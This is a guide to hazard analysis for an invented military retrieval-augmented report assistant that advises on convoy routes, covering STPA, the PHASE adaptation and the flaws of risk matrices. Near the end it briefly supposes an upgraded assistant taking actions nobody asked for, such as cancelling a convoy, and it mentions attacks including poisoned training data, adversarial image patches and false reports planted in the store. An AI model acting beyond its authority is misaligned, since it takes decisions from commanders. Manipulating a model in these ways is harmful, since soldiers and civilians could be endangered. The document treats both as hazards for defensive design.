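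Each entry names the controller, the kind of error, the action, the context and the hazard. The context needs the most care. "The analyst advises using Route Amber, and soldiers die" describes an outcome but doesn't show a designer what to prevent. "The analyst advises using Route Amber when the analyst wrongly believes it is clear" gives a cause instead of the true state of the road, so the team would stop looking for other possible causes.

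An entry should stay even if participants object that it could never lead to harm because of a safeguard, such as bomb-detection equipment on the lead vehicle. STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the equipment misses the bomb. The analyst's briefing should also be designed to be correct, even if a detector might make up for an error in it.

### Tracing two errors to their causes

Inverting the second entry gives the constraint that the analyst must not advise using Route Amber when a patrol has reported digging there. The analyst would comply but does not know about the report. Step 4 is to find out why the analyst might still give this advice, which leads to constraints that someone can act on.

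Leveson and Thomas sort the reasons for an unsafe control action into four groups. The controller may have failed physically, it may make decisions in a flawed way, another controller may have given it an unsafe instruction, or its process model may be wrong. A process model can be wrong because feedback was incorrect, misread, late or missing, or because the system was never designed to provide that feedback.

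In the original convoy case, retrieval missed the report that used a village name, so the analyst believes that nobody has reported a threat. The analyst could not notice the omission because the design provides no feedback about reports that retrieval leaves out. The analyst's way of deciding is another cause, because on a busy night the analyst does not check an unsurprising answer.

The team can now write a more useful constraint: "Before advising on a route, the analyst must have seen every stored report of a threat on or beside that route during the period, whatever place name the report uses." This constraint applies to the assistant, the index and the analyst together. An engineer could meet it with map positions, a list of village names or a different search method.

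The second trace starts from the advice that stays in force too long. In this version of the invented case, the analyst tells the commander at three on Thursday afternoon to use Route Amber at dawn. At nine that evening, a patrol reports two men digging beside the culvert. The data manager loads reports at noon each day, so this one will not enter the store until noon on Friday. At four on Friday morning, the careful analyst asks again. The assistant summarises the reports it has, the latest from Thursday morning, and writes that there has been no hostile activity on the route in the last 72 hours. The analyst leaves the advice in force.

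Here the feedback is late, but the delay isn't clear from its wording, because the assistant's sentence covers 72 hours and the reports behind it stop well short of that. The constraint is that the analyst must not leave route advice in force unless the reports behind it run to within a set number of hours of departure. The brigade has to choose the number, but the constraint can be listed before it does. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" (to be determined) in such places.

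They warn against stopping a trace too early. In one of their examples, an aircraft lands and the brake controller does not brake because it has received no touchdown signal. They mark this scenario as unfinished because it doesn't explain why the signal is missing. The wheels may have slid on a wet runway, a filter may have delayed the wheel-speed reading, or a crosswind landing may have produced conflicting signals. Each cause needs a different remedy. "The assistant gave a poor answer" is also unfinished, because it doesn't explain why the answer was poor.

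Step 4 also covers safe control actions that fail to take full effect. The analyst may warn the commander in time, but the radio cuts out, or the commander may change the route, but the last two trucks follow an old route card. The team traces these failures along the downward arrows, as it traced the missing report along the upward ones. Leveson and Thomas also ask whether an adversary could have caused each fault, which extends the method to deliberate attack.

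### What a part-by-part search finds

Many engineers would analyse the convoy case with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They divide a system into parts, list the ways each part can fail, and work out how each failure affects the whole system. For the report assistant, they might list a disk failure in the store, a search that times out, a model that invents a source, and a dead radio. All of these are worth finding, and engineers already know how to fix several of them.

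An imaginative engineer might add "search misses a relevant report", although the search worked as designed. The late report is even harder to identify as a hazard, because the data manager loaded the reports on schedule, the assistant summarised them accurately and the analyst checked again before dawn. The danger arose because the reports were loaded daily but the question was about the coming hour.

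Leveson and Thomas attribute the blind spot to analysing parts separately, which assumes that each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole, and that feedback loops and other indirect interactions do not matter. Those assumptions held well enough for older electromechanical equipment. For example, moisture corrodes a tank, the corrosion weakens the metal, and the pressure bursts the tank. An engineer can put a barrier between any two of these events. Software and human decisions fit such chains poorly, and it is hard to assign them a probability of failure.

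One accident they describe involved Navy aircraft carrying missiles. In a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The designers had written the software to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Every part worked as designed, but apparently nobody involved in the test knew the software could substitute missiles.

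*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, studied AI aids that would help crews defend against aircraft and missiles. The team divided an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and checking whether the target was destroyed, and drew an activity diagram for each. They then listed failure modes for three invented scenarios and assessed the risks with a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

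In the first scenario, a crew distrusts the AI's advice about an incoming ballistic missile and follows its own plan. The hazards the students identified include responding too slowly and choosing the wrong target. In the second, drones swarm a ship whose AI was trained on poor data and therefore misidentifies targets or responds ineffectively. The third concerns a forward base where two AI systems, one working at theatre level and the other at strategic level, give contradictory recommendations, so the attack may get through. The remedies include time limits for the AI's decisions, monthly updates to the training data, and advice from all the armed services on how to program the systems before deployment.

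Cruz and colleagues considered problems that arise between parts, such as distrust and contradictory advice, as well as broken parts. Their study shows that people who think in failure modes can find such problems. It is weaker evidence that they would find them reliably, because the students chose the three themes, partly from their own experience in missile defence and the Marine Corps.

A control diagram would give a team a routine way to find the third scenario. It would show two controllers, the strategic system and the theatre system, with arrows pointing down to the same launcher and nothing to settle a conflict between them. Leveson and Thomas list this among the flaws that a drawing can make obvious. The strategic system might try to save interceptors while the theatre system tries to fire them, and each action could be correct for that system's own task.

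Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim for STPA, that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed the method, and their only evidence for this claim is a general reference to presentations at STPA workshops. The accidents they describe are good evidence that interactions can kill people when no part has failed, but weaker evidence of how often an STPA team would have foreseen them, because Leveson and Thomas knew the outcomes when they chose the examples.

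### PHASE, an adaptation for AI

The most detailed test of the four steps on AI comes from outside defence. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems and turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

The first system was a linear regression model under development in the Netherlands to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The lead author worked from a published article and conversations with two people who had helped build the model. The second was a Canadian research project on using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas. Two researchers in that field, one of whom worked on insulin, met the lead author regularly over several months. The third was artists' use of image generators to plan videos, studied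 through eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

For each system, Rismani and colleagues set three boundaries, such as data processing, model integration and use, and drew a control diagram for each. For the image generator, they found 22 unsafe control actions in preparing data, 16 in combining its models and filters, and 9 in an artist's use of the finished tool, so a team that studied only use would have missed most of them.

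They kept STPA's four steps but changed what analysts look for in each:

| Step | What PHASE adds or changes | Application to the invented report assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Adds losses such as privacy and fairness, and draws boundaries around development and use instead of the model | Include the villagers' privacy and the choice of which reports enter the store |
| Control diagram | Adds data sets, models and filters, and allows a component to change roles | Draw the assistant as an adviser, then as a gatekeeper |
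| Unsafe control actions | Keeps the four kinds but looks for malfunctions, poor design choices or misuse, and failures of coordination | Ask who tells the data manager about a change in patrol times |
| Causes | Adds changes in a model's abilities or uses that outpace its safeguards | Ask what happens when the supplier replaces the model |

The change of roles matters most for advisory tools. If doctors may ignore the sepsis alarm, it is feedback, and they sit at the top of the diagram. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm constrains them and moves above them, although the software is the same. Similarly, if the brigade ordered that no convoy may leave unless the assistant reports a clear road, the assistant would control departures, even though its designers still described it as an aid in the manuals. The team should draw both versions and ask which matches practice on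 a busy night.

Rismani and colleagues also found many missing feedback loops between teams. Developers of an image generator often use data that another group collected earlier, but have no way to tell that group about defects in the data. Similarly, nobody in the convoy case tells the patrols that a village name can hide their report, so they keep using village names.

The three cases make it plausible that the four steps work for quite different kinds of AI. They cannot show that PHASE finds more hazards than another method would, because the lead author conducted the analyses, wrote the guideline and judged its benefits with the co-authors. None of the cases was a military system or a language model answering from retrieved documents, and the insulin system was still at the research stage. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions,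 and suggest that several people, preferably with different backgrounds, do the analysis and compare their lists. They also concede that arrows for control and feedback fit poorly when people reach a decision together, as a commander and a trusted analyst often do.

### Why AI teams skip the analysis

*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports interviews with eight people whose work involved the risks of complex systems. Four worked in industry, three were consultants and one taught software engineering for AI. Only one described a formal process that a company followed and tracked.

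The interviewees skipped hazard analysis even though all eight thought it important to consider hazards. Firms outside regulated industries had few incentives to do the work, and some organisations avoided looking for hazards because knowing about them might make the organisation culpable. One interviewee's employer knew of specialist software but would not pay for it, so the team tracked its work in spreadsheets, which made it difficult to keep hazards linked to the design as both changed.

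Expertise also went unused. A colleague said one designer was left out of the discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title." Another interviewee reported that engineers withheld details from the safety team because they thought it was not technical enough.

The most direct objection to methods like STPA was that they are too slow. One interviewee had devised a new hazard analysis and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for its timetable. Another said that as soon as a review ended, the team had to start again because the system had changed. A consultant described a client that struggled to train and support its staff in STPA.

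Martelaro and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They approached 37 people, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in safety than most. The US Department of Defense funded the work, but the interviews were not a study of defence programmes, where contracts and safety standards can require an analysis that a software firm would skip. Organisations that are required to do the analysis may still not take it seriously. One of the consultants complained that some organisations did it mainly to placate newer staff.

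### Saving time, with and without language models

In the image-generator case, PHASE's lead author spent 10 to 12 hours analysing each of the three boundaries, or about 30 to 36 hours in all, in addition to the time spent on interviews and the workshop. She was an experienced analyst working largely alone. A group of officers and engineers would use more person-hours, but its members could question one another on the spot.

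That is manageable for one brigade tool, even under the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting frontier models. Repeating the whole analysis for every update would be much harder, but the references between steps reduce the work. If the supplier changes only how the assistant writes summaries, the team can review the causes that involve the summary and skip the data manager's access rules. It must still check that the change is as narrow as the supplier claims.

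A language model can also save time by drafting part of the analysis. Pairing the five control actions in the brigade's diagram with the four kinds of error gives 20 cells to fill, and a model can propose entries for all of them in minutes.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues tested this idea in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), using ChatGPT for STPA on an automatic emergency brake for cars and a system for managing electricity demand. They compared ways of dividing the work, from a single request to repeated exchanges in which human experts reviewed the answers. ChatGPT alone was inadequate because its answers were unreliable. When the collaboration was carefully designed, ChatGPT and human experts together could do better than human experts alone. Neither input complexity nor common advice on writing prompts made a statistically significant difference.

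Models have improved greatly since 2023, so the study is a poor guide to how many errors a current one would make. Its finding about human review will probably hold for longer, because some of the missing knowledge is local. Someone has to tell a general model that this brigade's patrols name villages or that its data manager loads reports at noon. A team that already knows to supply these facts has done much of the difficult work.

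A fluent draft can also look complete when it isn't, which is the same problem the team is trying to find in the report assistant. The team should therefore write its own entries for the most important control actions before it opens the model's list. It can then use the list to find entries it missed, and ask a mission expert to confirm the context of each new entry and an engineer to confirm the cause. The team should remove entries that lead to no hazard, or it will again have the long lists that overwhelm users and managers. The control diagram may reveal where a unit is vulnerable, so the model must run on a network approved for that information.

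## Six ready-made hazard scenarios and how to rank them

A control diagram shows a team where to look, but someone still has to think of what could go wrong there. Charnetzki and Pomales ran into this problem, which also arises outside defence. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, makes the same point about industrial machinery, where a sufficiently complete list of hazards often takes expert workshops and several rounds of review.

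Published lists offer a starting point, but they can be too long for a brigade intelligence officer to weigh in an afternoon. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) condenses about 50 frameworks and reports on trustworthy AI into 11 categories and 66 specific needs, such as "traceable" and "resilient".

Charnetzki and Pomales derived their six scenarios by applying STPA to their general model and drawing the hazards from earlier work, including a US government profile of generative AI risks and a 2025 study of real incidents. They cite a talk by Schulker (2024), *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, for STPA. They describe the six as the most common worst cases but give no incident counts to support that.

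### A chain from query to harm

The general model, called a reference model, is a chain of four events. A person enters a query, the RAG-LLM generates an output, a person acts or makes a decision, and harm may occur. In the invented convoy case, the query is the analyst's typed request and the output is the summary. The action is the advice to the commander and the choice of road, and the harm comes from the bomb in the culvert.

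Hazards can enter the chain at the query, where a user may misuse the system by accident or on purpose. They can also enter at the output, where Charnetzki and Pomales separate poor quality from unacceptable content. A poor-quality output may be incorrect, irrelevant, incomplete, biased, too uniform, too certain or in the wrong form, or it may rest on faulty reasoning. Unacceptable content includes leaked secrets, material the user is not authorised to see, and information that would help someone build a chemical weapon or attack a network.

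An output can be excellent and still be unacceptable. If the report assistant correctly names the villager who told the police about the two men with shovels, its accuracy puts the villager in danger. Tests that only check whether answers are correct would pass that output.

A bad output does no harm until somebody acts on it. In the model, the user can therefore prevent harm by noticing the fault, overriding the output or switching to another way of working. The user can also fail at each of these points, and three of the six scenarios describe such failures. The model also shows where guardrails could prevent, detect or correct a hazard.

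### The six scenarios in one headquarters

For each scenario, the team asks stakeholders a few questions about the system and its use. The answers below come from the invented brigade.

In one scenario, a malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content. For example, a soldier paid by a militia asks the brigade's assistant which roads nobody has patrolled this week, and gets a list. Malicious content can consist of true facts, and this list could be more useful to the militia than instructions for making explosives. The team asks whether the public will use the system, whether it contains sensitive information and what access it has to other systems on the network. The brigade's assistant is closed to the public, but it holds many sensitive reports. If it can also send messages, the soldier may be able to use it to send the list to the militia.

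Unauthorised use involves no ill will. The targeting officer who asks which house the two men came from has a valid login and wants to protect the convoy. The team asks which activities in the workflow require a person or are especially risky or consequential, and then whether the data could support other activities of that kind. The second question is most likely to reveal the targeting officer's use, because reports about roads also record where people live, and the activity diagram doesn't include targeting.

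Sometimes the system generates unacceptable content in response to a harmless prompt. For example, an analyst asks what has happened near the culvert this week, the assistant quotes the police message that names the villager, and the analyst pastes the paragraph into a briefing for thirty people. To find such cases, the team asks whether users' subjects are likely to involve sensitive topics, whether they might trigger biases in the system or its data, and whether someone could infer information about the system from the data it holds. Biased data is a risk here because the brigade's patrols visit some villages far more often than others, so an innocent question about "troublesome villages" could produce a list of the places with the most patrol reports.

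The original convoy case belongs to the scenario in which output of unacceptable quality goes undetected. The team's four questions are:

- Are users likely to ask for complex reasoning or for a synthesis of many documents?
- Does the data contradict itself or public information?
- Does the data answer users' questions directly, or must the system infer the answer?
- How will users judge whether an output is good enough?

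The brigade's analysts admit that they judge a summary by how well it reads and whether it cites sources, so a summary that omits the sixth report passes both checks.

In this scenario, the user notices that an output is wrong but is unable to correct it. Suppose a neighbouring brigade has its own Route Amber and the assistant keeps mixing up the two. The analyst sees the mistake and rewrites the request, but it happens again. The analyst's brigade has closed its old search tool to save money, and the convoy leaves in ten minutes. The team asks how the system lets users respond to a bad output, what fallbacks or fail-safes exist, and how users engage them. If the answer is "they can always go back to the reports", the team needs to ask how long that takes.

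The last scenario covers a user who relies on the system too much or too little. For example, one analyst stops opening the sources after forty good summaries, while a colleague whom the assistant has misled twice reads every report by hand and finishes after the convoy has left. The team asks whether the workflow requires a person to review and explicitly approve the output, whether users might lose skill at the tasks the system takes over, and what might cause someone not to adopt it. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse. Frequent warnings might prompt the first analyst to check the sources again but deepen the second analyst's distrust of the system.

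### Two ratings and three possible rankings

AI experts use the answers, the reference model and the system's own activity diagram to rate each hazard's prevalence, which Charnetzki and Pomales call the AI technical risk. Users and mission experts then rate each hazard's mission impact, and the team uses both ratings to decide what to test first.

With this split, the engineer doesn't have to guess how much harm a late convoy would do, and the officer doesn't have to guess how often retrieval fails. But the engineer still needs facts that only users can supply, such as the patrols' habit of using village names, so users should answer the questions before the ratings begin, with the engineer present.

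Charnetzki and Pomales give example ratings for their fictional business-intelligence case but don't say how to combine the two ratings. The table reproduces their ratings and adds three ways to rank the scenarios, counting low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3.

| Scenario | Technical risk | Mission impact | Multiplied | Added | Impact compared first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content obtained on purpose | High | Moderate | 6 (2nd) | 5 (2nd) | 3rd |
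| Unauthorised use | Low | Moderate | 2 (5th) | 3 (5th) | 5th |
| Unacceptable content from a harmless prompt | Low | Low | 1 (6th) | 2 (6th) | 6th |
| Poor output goes unnoticed | High | High | 9 (1st) | 6 (1st) | 1st |
| Poor output cannot be corrected | Low | High | 3 (4th) | 4 (joint 3rd) | 2nd |
| Too much or too little reliance | Moderate | Moderate | 4 (3rd) | 4 (joint 3rd) | 4th |

The hazard of an output that users cannot correct ranks fourth if the team multiplies impact by technical risk, but second if the team compares impact first and uses technical risk to break ties. The experts' view of the hazard is the same in both cases. If testers can examine only three scenarios, multiplying means that nobody tests whether an analyst can override a bad answer. Under the impact-first ranking, they test the override but not reliance.

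The ratings would not carry over to the brigade. A business loses money if it leaks a forecast, but a leaked patrol pattern could get soldiers killed, so the brigade's mission experts would probably rate malicious use as high in impact. Whether it ranked first would then depend only on how the ratings are combined, and it would tie with unnoticed errors under all three methods.

### What a risk matrix hides

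A risk matrix is a table that turns a likelihood and a severity into a priority. Safety engineers have used these tables for decades, and writers on AI have adopted them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for people drafting standards on general-purpose AI, describes one that scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. In its example, a likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1 per cent, and a 5 means a chance above 90 per cent. A severity of 1 is a mild inconvenience, and a 5 is a death or damage above 10 million dollars. A death with a chance below 1 per cent therefore gets the same score, 5, as a mild inconvenience with a chance above 90 per cent.

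The arithmetic goes wrong because the scores only put things in order. A severity score of 4 doesn't mean a hazard is twice as bad as one scored 2. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on such scales. People would hesitate to multiply "high risk" by "moderate impact", but the same operation looks reasonable once numbers replace the words.

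The ranking can even come out backwards. Krisper repeats an example of two fuel leaks rated under MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the US military's system safety standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating. The first leak is rated a medium risk because a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, and the second is rated a high risk because a ten-pound spill counts as marginal or critical. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

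Even the direction of the scale can change the ranking. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example from the researcher Bratvold, in which "severe losses" ranked above "blowout prevention" until someone reversed the scoring. MITRE's ratings have the same problem. If the team numbers high as 1 and low as 3, multiplies, and puts the smallest product first, output that cannot be corrected scores 3 and moves ahead of reliance, which scores 4. According to a summary by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, a review that Bratvold's criticism draws on found 30 papers published since 2000 that promoted risk matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, after repeated examples were removed.

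Matrices also give the same score to very different risks. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) shows that, with numerical bands like those in published standards, two scenarios with equal products can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox calculated that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many military hazards are either frequent and mild or rare and severe, and Cox found that for sets of hazards like these, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

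Scores can legitimately be added if they are logarithms, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a page of guidance for safety staff, includes a matrix of this kind from the International Maritime Organization, in which each step up represents a fixed multiple of frequency or severity. The brigade could do the same, but it would first have to say how much worse each step is. A team that multiplies scores of 1, 2 and 3 assumes these ratios without discussing them. Suppose each step in technical risk means ten times as many occurrences. Output that cannot be corrected then ranks second if a high impact is more than a hundred times as bad as a moderate one, and joint third if a high impact is only ten times as bad.

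Other weaknesses come from how people divide up and rate the hazards. The UK Ministry of Defence warns of "accident splitting", in which an analyst turns one hazard into several, each apparently less risky. If the brigade separated excessive reliance from insufficient reliance and rated each as low in technical risk, both would drop from a product of 4 to 2, although the workload and the danger would be unchanged. The ministry adds that experts who know the matrix in advance may lean, consciously or not, towards ratings that attract less attention from senior managers.

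A matrix also rates each hazard separately, although two of the six depend directly on each other. In an invented example, the assistant produces 100 poor summaries. The analysts notice 20 and correct 15 of those, so 80 unnoticed and 5 noticed but uncorrected summaries reach commanders. The developers then improve the display of sources, and the analysts notice 80 and correct 60, still three in four. Now 20 unnoticed and 20 noticed but uncorrected summaries reach commanders. The total has fallen from 85 to 40, but the scenario in which analysts notice errors and fail to correct them looks four times as bad. A team should rate the two scenarios again together whenever a design change affects either one.

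### Giving an AI error a probability

Krisper would replace ratings with estimated ranges and probabilities, which a computer can combine by running thousands of simulated cases. This works well where engineers have records of past failures, but the numbers are much harder to get for AI.

Devoid and Middendorf, who wrote *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* (2024), are safety engineers at a company that analyses such systems. They think the usual calculation, which combines severity with the probability of a mishap, doesn't work for learned components because the probability of a wrong classification is hard to determine. A wrong classification is also only a source of hazards, and whether it leads to an accident depends on what the rest of the system does with it. They accept that a success rate measured in tests can sometimes serve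 as the probability, but warn that even a slight change in operating conditions can alter that rate significantly.

Suppose testers put 500 questions to the report assistant and it misses a relevant report in ten cases, or 2 per cent. All the test reports identified places by route name. When a new unit arrives and its patrols use village names instead, the 2 per cent figure no longer applies to the analysts' work. Even a stable miss rate would be only one factor in the chance of a death. The team would also need to estimate the chances that the missed report concerned a real threat, that the analyst did not find it some other way, that the commander chose that road and that the bomb went off. The last few depend on a militia that watches which roads the convoys take.

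The frequency of malicious use is even harder to estimate, because it depends on a person's decision. Koessler and Schuett, in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), suggest that companies developing advanced AI could rate vulnerability when likelihood is too uncertain. The brigade would then ask how easily a corrupt soldier could get a list of unpatrolled roads, rather than how often one will request it. An engineer can investigate this by trying to get the list. Charnetzki and Pomales already ask about access and sensitive data, so their technical risk for this scenario is probably closer to a measure of vulnerability than of likelihood.

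### Why teams still use ratings

Most critics and defenders of risk matrices agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Even Cox concluded that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a matrix as a rough first sift, followed by closer analysis of the risks that rank high. It advises against using one to show that a system has met a numerical safety target, or as the only method for a complex or high-consequence problem. Koessler and Schuett recognise that the scales only give an order, but still strongly recommend matrices to AI companies because they are easy to use and allow comparisons between different types of risk.

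Julian Talbot, who writes about risk on his own website, objects that the critics examine poorly defined matrices in isolation from the information people feed into them in practice. This is a fair objection to some of the mathematics, which assumes randomly chosen hazards. But a matrix with undefined labels of low, moderate and high is itself poorly defined, so the objection is less help to a team using one.

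Better labels seem to help readers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants. In the first, members of the British public saw invented flood risks in one of three matrix designs or in a short paragraph of text, then answered questions comparing the risks. Matrices were not always better than text. Numbering the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 improved understanding when each level really was five times the one below. Participants preferred reducing a risk's impact to reducing its likelihood, and redesigning the matrix did not change that.

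The experiments suggest that a commander shown "4 out of 9" may interpret it differently than the hazard team intended. They provide little evidence about whether the team's own judgements will be good, because the participants only read ratings, while a hazard team also has to produce them.

With only six scenarios, the brigade can avoid most of the arithmetic. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs in MITRE's example, one scenario is at least as high as the other on both ratings and higher on one, so every sensible method puts them in the same order. The two exceptions compare output that cannot be corrected with malicious use and with reliance. Mission experts can discuss these directly, for example by considering whether they would rather face a rare bad answer that an analyst cannot override or a more common habit of trusting the assistant too much. Their reasons will be more useful to the deployment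 authority than a score of 3 or 4 from multiplying the ratings. This approach assumes that the ratings are right and that two hazards with the same label are roughly equal, which the team can check by asking each rater for an example.

### Severity and likelihood in MITRE's earlier protocol

The Risk Discovery Protocol, whose opening interview supplied questions for the user stories, ends with a more detailed rating exercise. If a stakeholder has listed ten or more concerns, they first cut the list to about six. For each one, the interviewer asks for the worst credible impact of leaving it unaddressed, then a severity, a likelihood and the reason for each. Ward and colleagues define five levels of severity:

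| Level | Severity of the negative impact |
|---|---|
| Very high | Multiple severe or catastrophic impacts |
| High | Severe or catastrophic: major damage, loss or harm |
| Moderate | Serious: significant damage, loss or harm |
| Low | Limited: minor damage, loss or harm |
| Very low | Negligible |

Stakeholders choose one of two scales for likelihood, depending on whether they find it easier to think about a year or a single use.

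| Level | Times per year | Times per use of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | More than 100 | Every use |
| High | 10 to 100 | Up to once in 10 uses |
| Moderate | 1 to 10 | Once in 10 to once in 100 |
| Low | Less than once a year, more than once in 10 years | Once in 100 to once in 1,000 |
| Very low | Less than once in 10 years | Less than once in 1,000 |

These definitions improve on three undefined words, but ratings still depend heavily on the choice of scale. Suppose the brigade's analysts use the assistant ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year, and one use in 2,000 leads to a convoy taking a dangerous road. The likelihood is very low per use, but the hazard occurs nearly twice a year, which is moderate on the yearly scale. An engineer who thinks about individual answers and a commander who thinks about a year's convoys could both rate the hazard correctly and still disagree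 by two levels. Ward and colleagues say in a footnote that absolute ratings from the two scales are not directly comparable, but they expect the order of priorities to be similar on either scale, provided that each stakeholder uses the same one throughout.

The protocol takes the combined risk from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology matrix instead of multiplying. The stakeholder then states an acceptable level of risk for each concern. Ward and colleagues recommend starting the priority list with the risks that exceed their acceptable level by the most. This moves up hazards that would rank low by risk level alone. The brigade might rate the risk of unauthorised targeting as low and still put it near the top, because its commander will accept only a very low risk of a raid on the wrong house. The report template measures the gap by subtracting one numbered level from another,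 so Krisper's objection to arithmetic on ordered labels applies here too.

Charnetzki and Pomales show one pair of ratings for each scenario, but under the protocol the team produces two sets, one for the system "as is" and one for the system at deployment. While the report assistant is a prototype with old reports in its store, the worst credible result of a missing report is a wasted afternoon, but once convoys depend on it, the worst is several deaths. Some hazards rate higher now than they will at deployment, for example if the developers' temporary accounts give outsiders access that the brigade will later close. The current ratings help developers decide what to fix this month, and the deployment ratings help them decide what must be ready before anyone depends on the system. The team can also compare the deployment ratings with the ratings it gives at the second session.

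American programmes can also use a third scale, from the US Department of Defense's voluntary *Defense AI Guide on Risk*. The lowest of its four probability levels, "very unlikely", runs from about 0 to 20 per cent, so a fault in one summary out of six would fall into the same band as a fault in one out of 6,000. In a worked example, the score of a risk with extreme consequences falls from 12 to 4 when mitigation moves its probability from "likely" to "very unlikely". Elsewhere in the guide, hypothetical stakeholders accept only risks that score below 6, which would include the mitigated risk. They also insist on zero risk of harm to people, which no system advising on convoy routes could meet. The brigade would do better with the protocol's finer bands, which can separate a one-in-six failure from a one-in-a-thousand one.

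### Hazards outside the six

The reference model assumes that someone types the query and someone acts on the output. In many military systems, nobody does the latter. Devoid and Middendorf give the example of an uncrewed aircraft whose onboard model triggers the release of a payload. Half of the scenarios do not apply to such a system, because they involve a user who overlooks a poor output, fails to correct it or trusts it too much. A poor output is still a hazard, since the system acts on it directly. Ward and colleagues list "human out of the loop" as one pattern of interaction between people and AI, but none of the six scenarios covers it.

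A small upgrade could create the same difficulty for the report assistant. If the developers let it send a revised route straight to the drivers' tablets when a new report arrives, there would be no query to vet and no analyst to check the advice. The assistant might also take steps that nobody asked for, such as cancelling a convoy. To cover this version, the team would need to add the assistant's action to the chain after its output, and ask who could stop that action and how quickly. STPA would help because its four kinds of unsafe control action apply to software as well as to people.

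The six scenarios also omit attackers other than the user. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) lists attacks on AI-enabled systems that conventional equipment does not face, including poisoned training data and visual patches that cause a model to misclassify images. Neither requires a login, and nor does the false police report in the brigade's misuse stories. A team using the six scenarios would record the effect of that report as poor output that goes unnoticed, and might improve the analyst's check, but would not be prompted to ask who can write to the store.

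The chain also doesn't cover a system that gives no output. If the assistant goes offline an hour before a convoy leaves, the brigade faces a hazard even though the assistant gave no bad answer. The chain describes only one AI system, although another model might write the brigade's drone summaries. The Defense AI Guide on Risk tries to account for links between systems by adding a share of one system's risk score to the other's. If the first system scores 7 for social risks and has a 30 per cent influence on the second, the second system's score rises by 2.1 points. The decimal is hard to justify when the original scores are only ranks, but the guide at least requires the team to write down which systems depend on which.

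The greater danger with a ready-made list may be that it looks complete. Participants can sort their worries under the six headings, find that every heading has something under it, and stop looking for other hazards. Krisper notes that a missing factor is hard to detect with any method of risk assessment, numerical or not. Charnetzki and Pomales intend programmes to adapt the scenarios, but that is easier than noticing a hazard the list omits.

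The order of questions in the Risk Discovery Protocol offers some protection. Interviewers ask stakeholders for their own concerns before showing them the landscape of assurance needs. They then present up to three similar past cases, go through the 11 categories one by one, and ask whether anything is missing from the landscape. The brigade's team can likewise sort the entries from its control diagram under the six scenarios and see which ones don't fit. The leftover entries would include the radio failing after the analyst has warned the commander, the last two trucks having an old route card, and the analyst never hearing what happened to a convoy. Any of these could put soldiers on the wrong road without the system producing a bad output.

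## Turning hazards into design choices and guardrails

Once a team has ranked its hazards, it has to choose a remedy for each. The easiest remedies to agree on, such as a line in the user manual, are usually the weakest, so safety engineers consider the options in a fixed order, strongest first. MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), lists five: choosing a design without the hazard, altering the design, adding engineered safety features, adding warning devices, and relying on signs, procedures and training. Engineers move down the list only when the stronger options are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough.

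The department amended the standard in September 2023, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists that version as current. It may be revised again. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard.

For a system like the report assistant, a team can adapt the order as follows:

1. Take the AI out of the step.
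2. Narrow its task or its data.
3. Prevent the hazard.
4. Detect the hazard.
5. Let a person correct the output.
6. Only then rely on training and general warnings.

### Removing or narrowing the AI's part

In the invented convoy case, the brigade could remove the AI from retrieval and writing, so that the analyst searches for reports on a map and reads them. This would remove the AI's hazards in those two steps and the need to test for them. But the brigade wanted the assistant because its analysts cannot read everything in the twenty minutes before a convoy leaves. An analyst working by hand might miss the same report or find it after the convoy's departure time. As a compromise, the assistant could retrieve reports but not summarise them. It could still miss the patrol's report, but it would not write a fluent paragraph telling the analyst that the road was clear.

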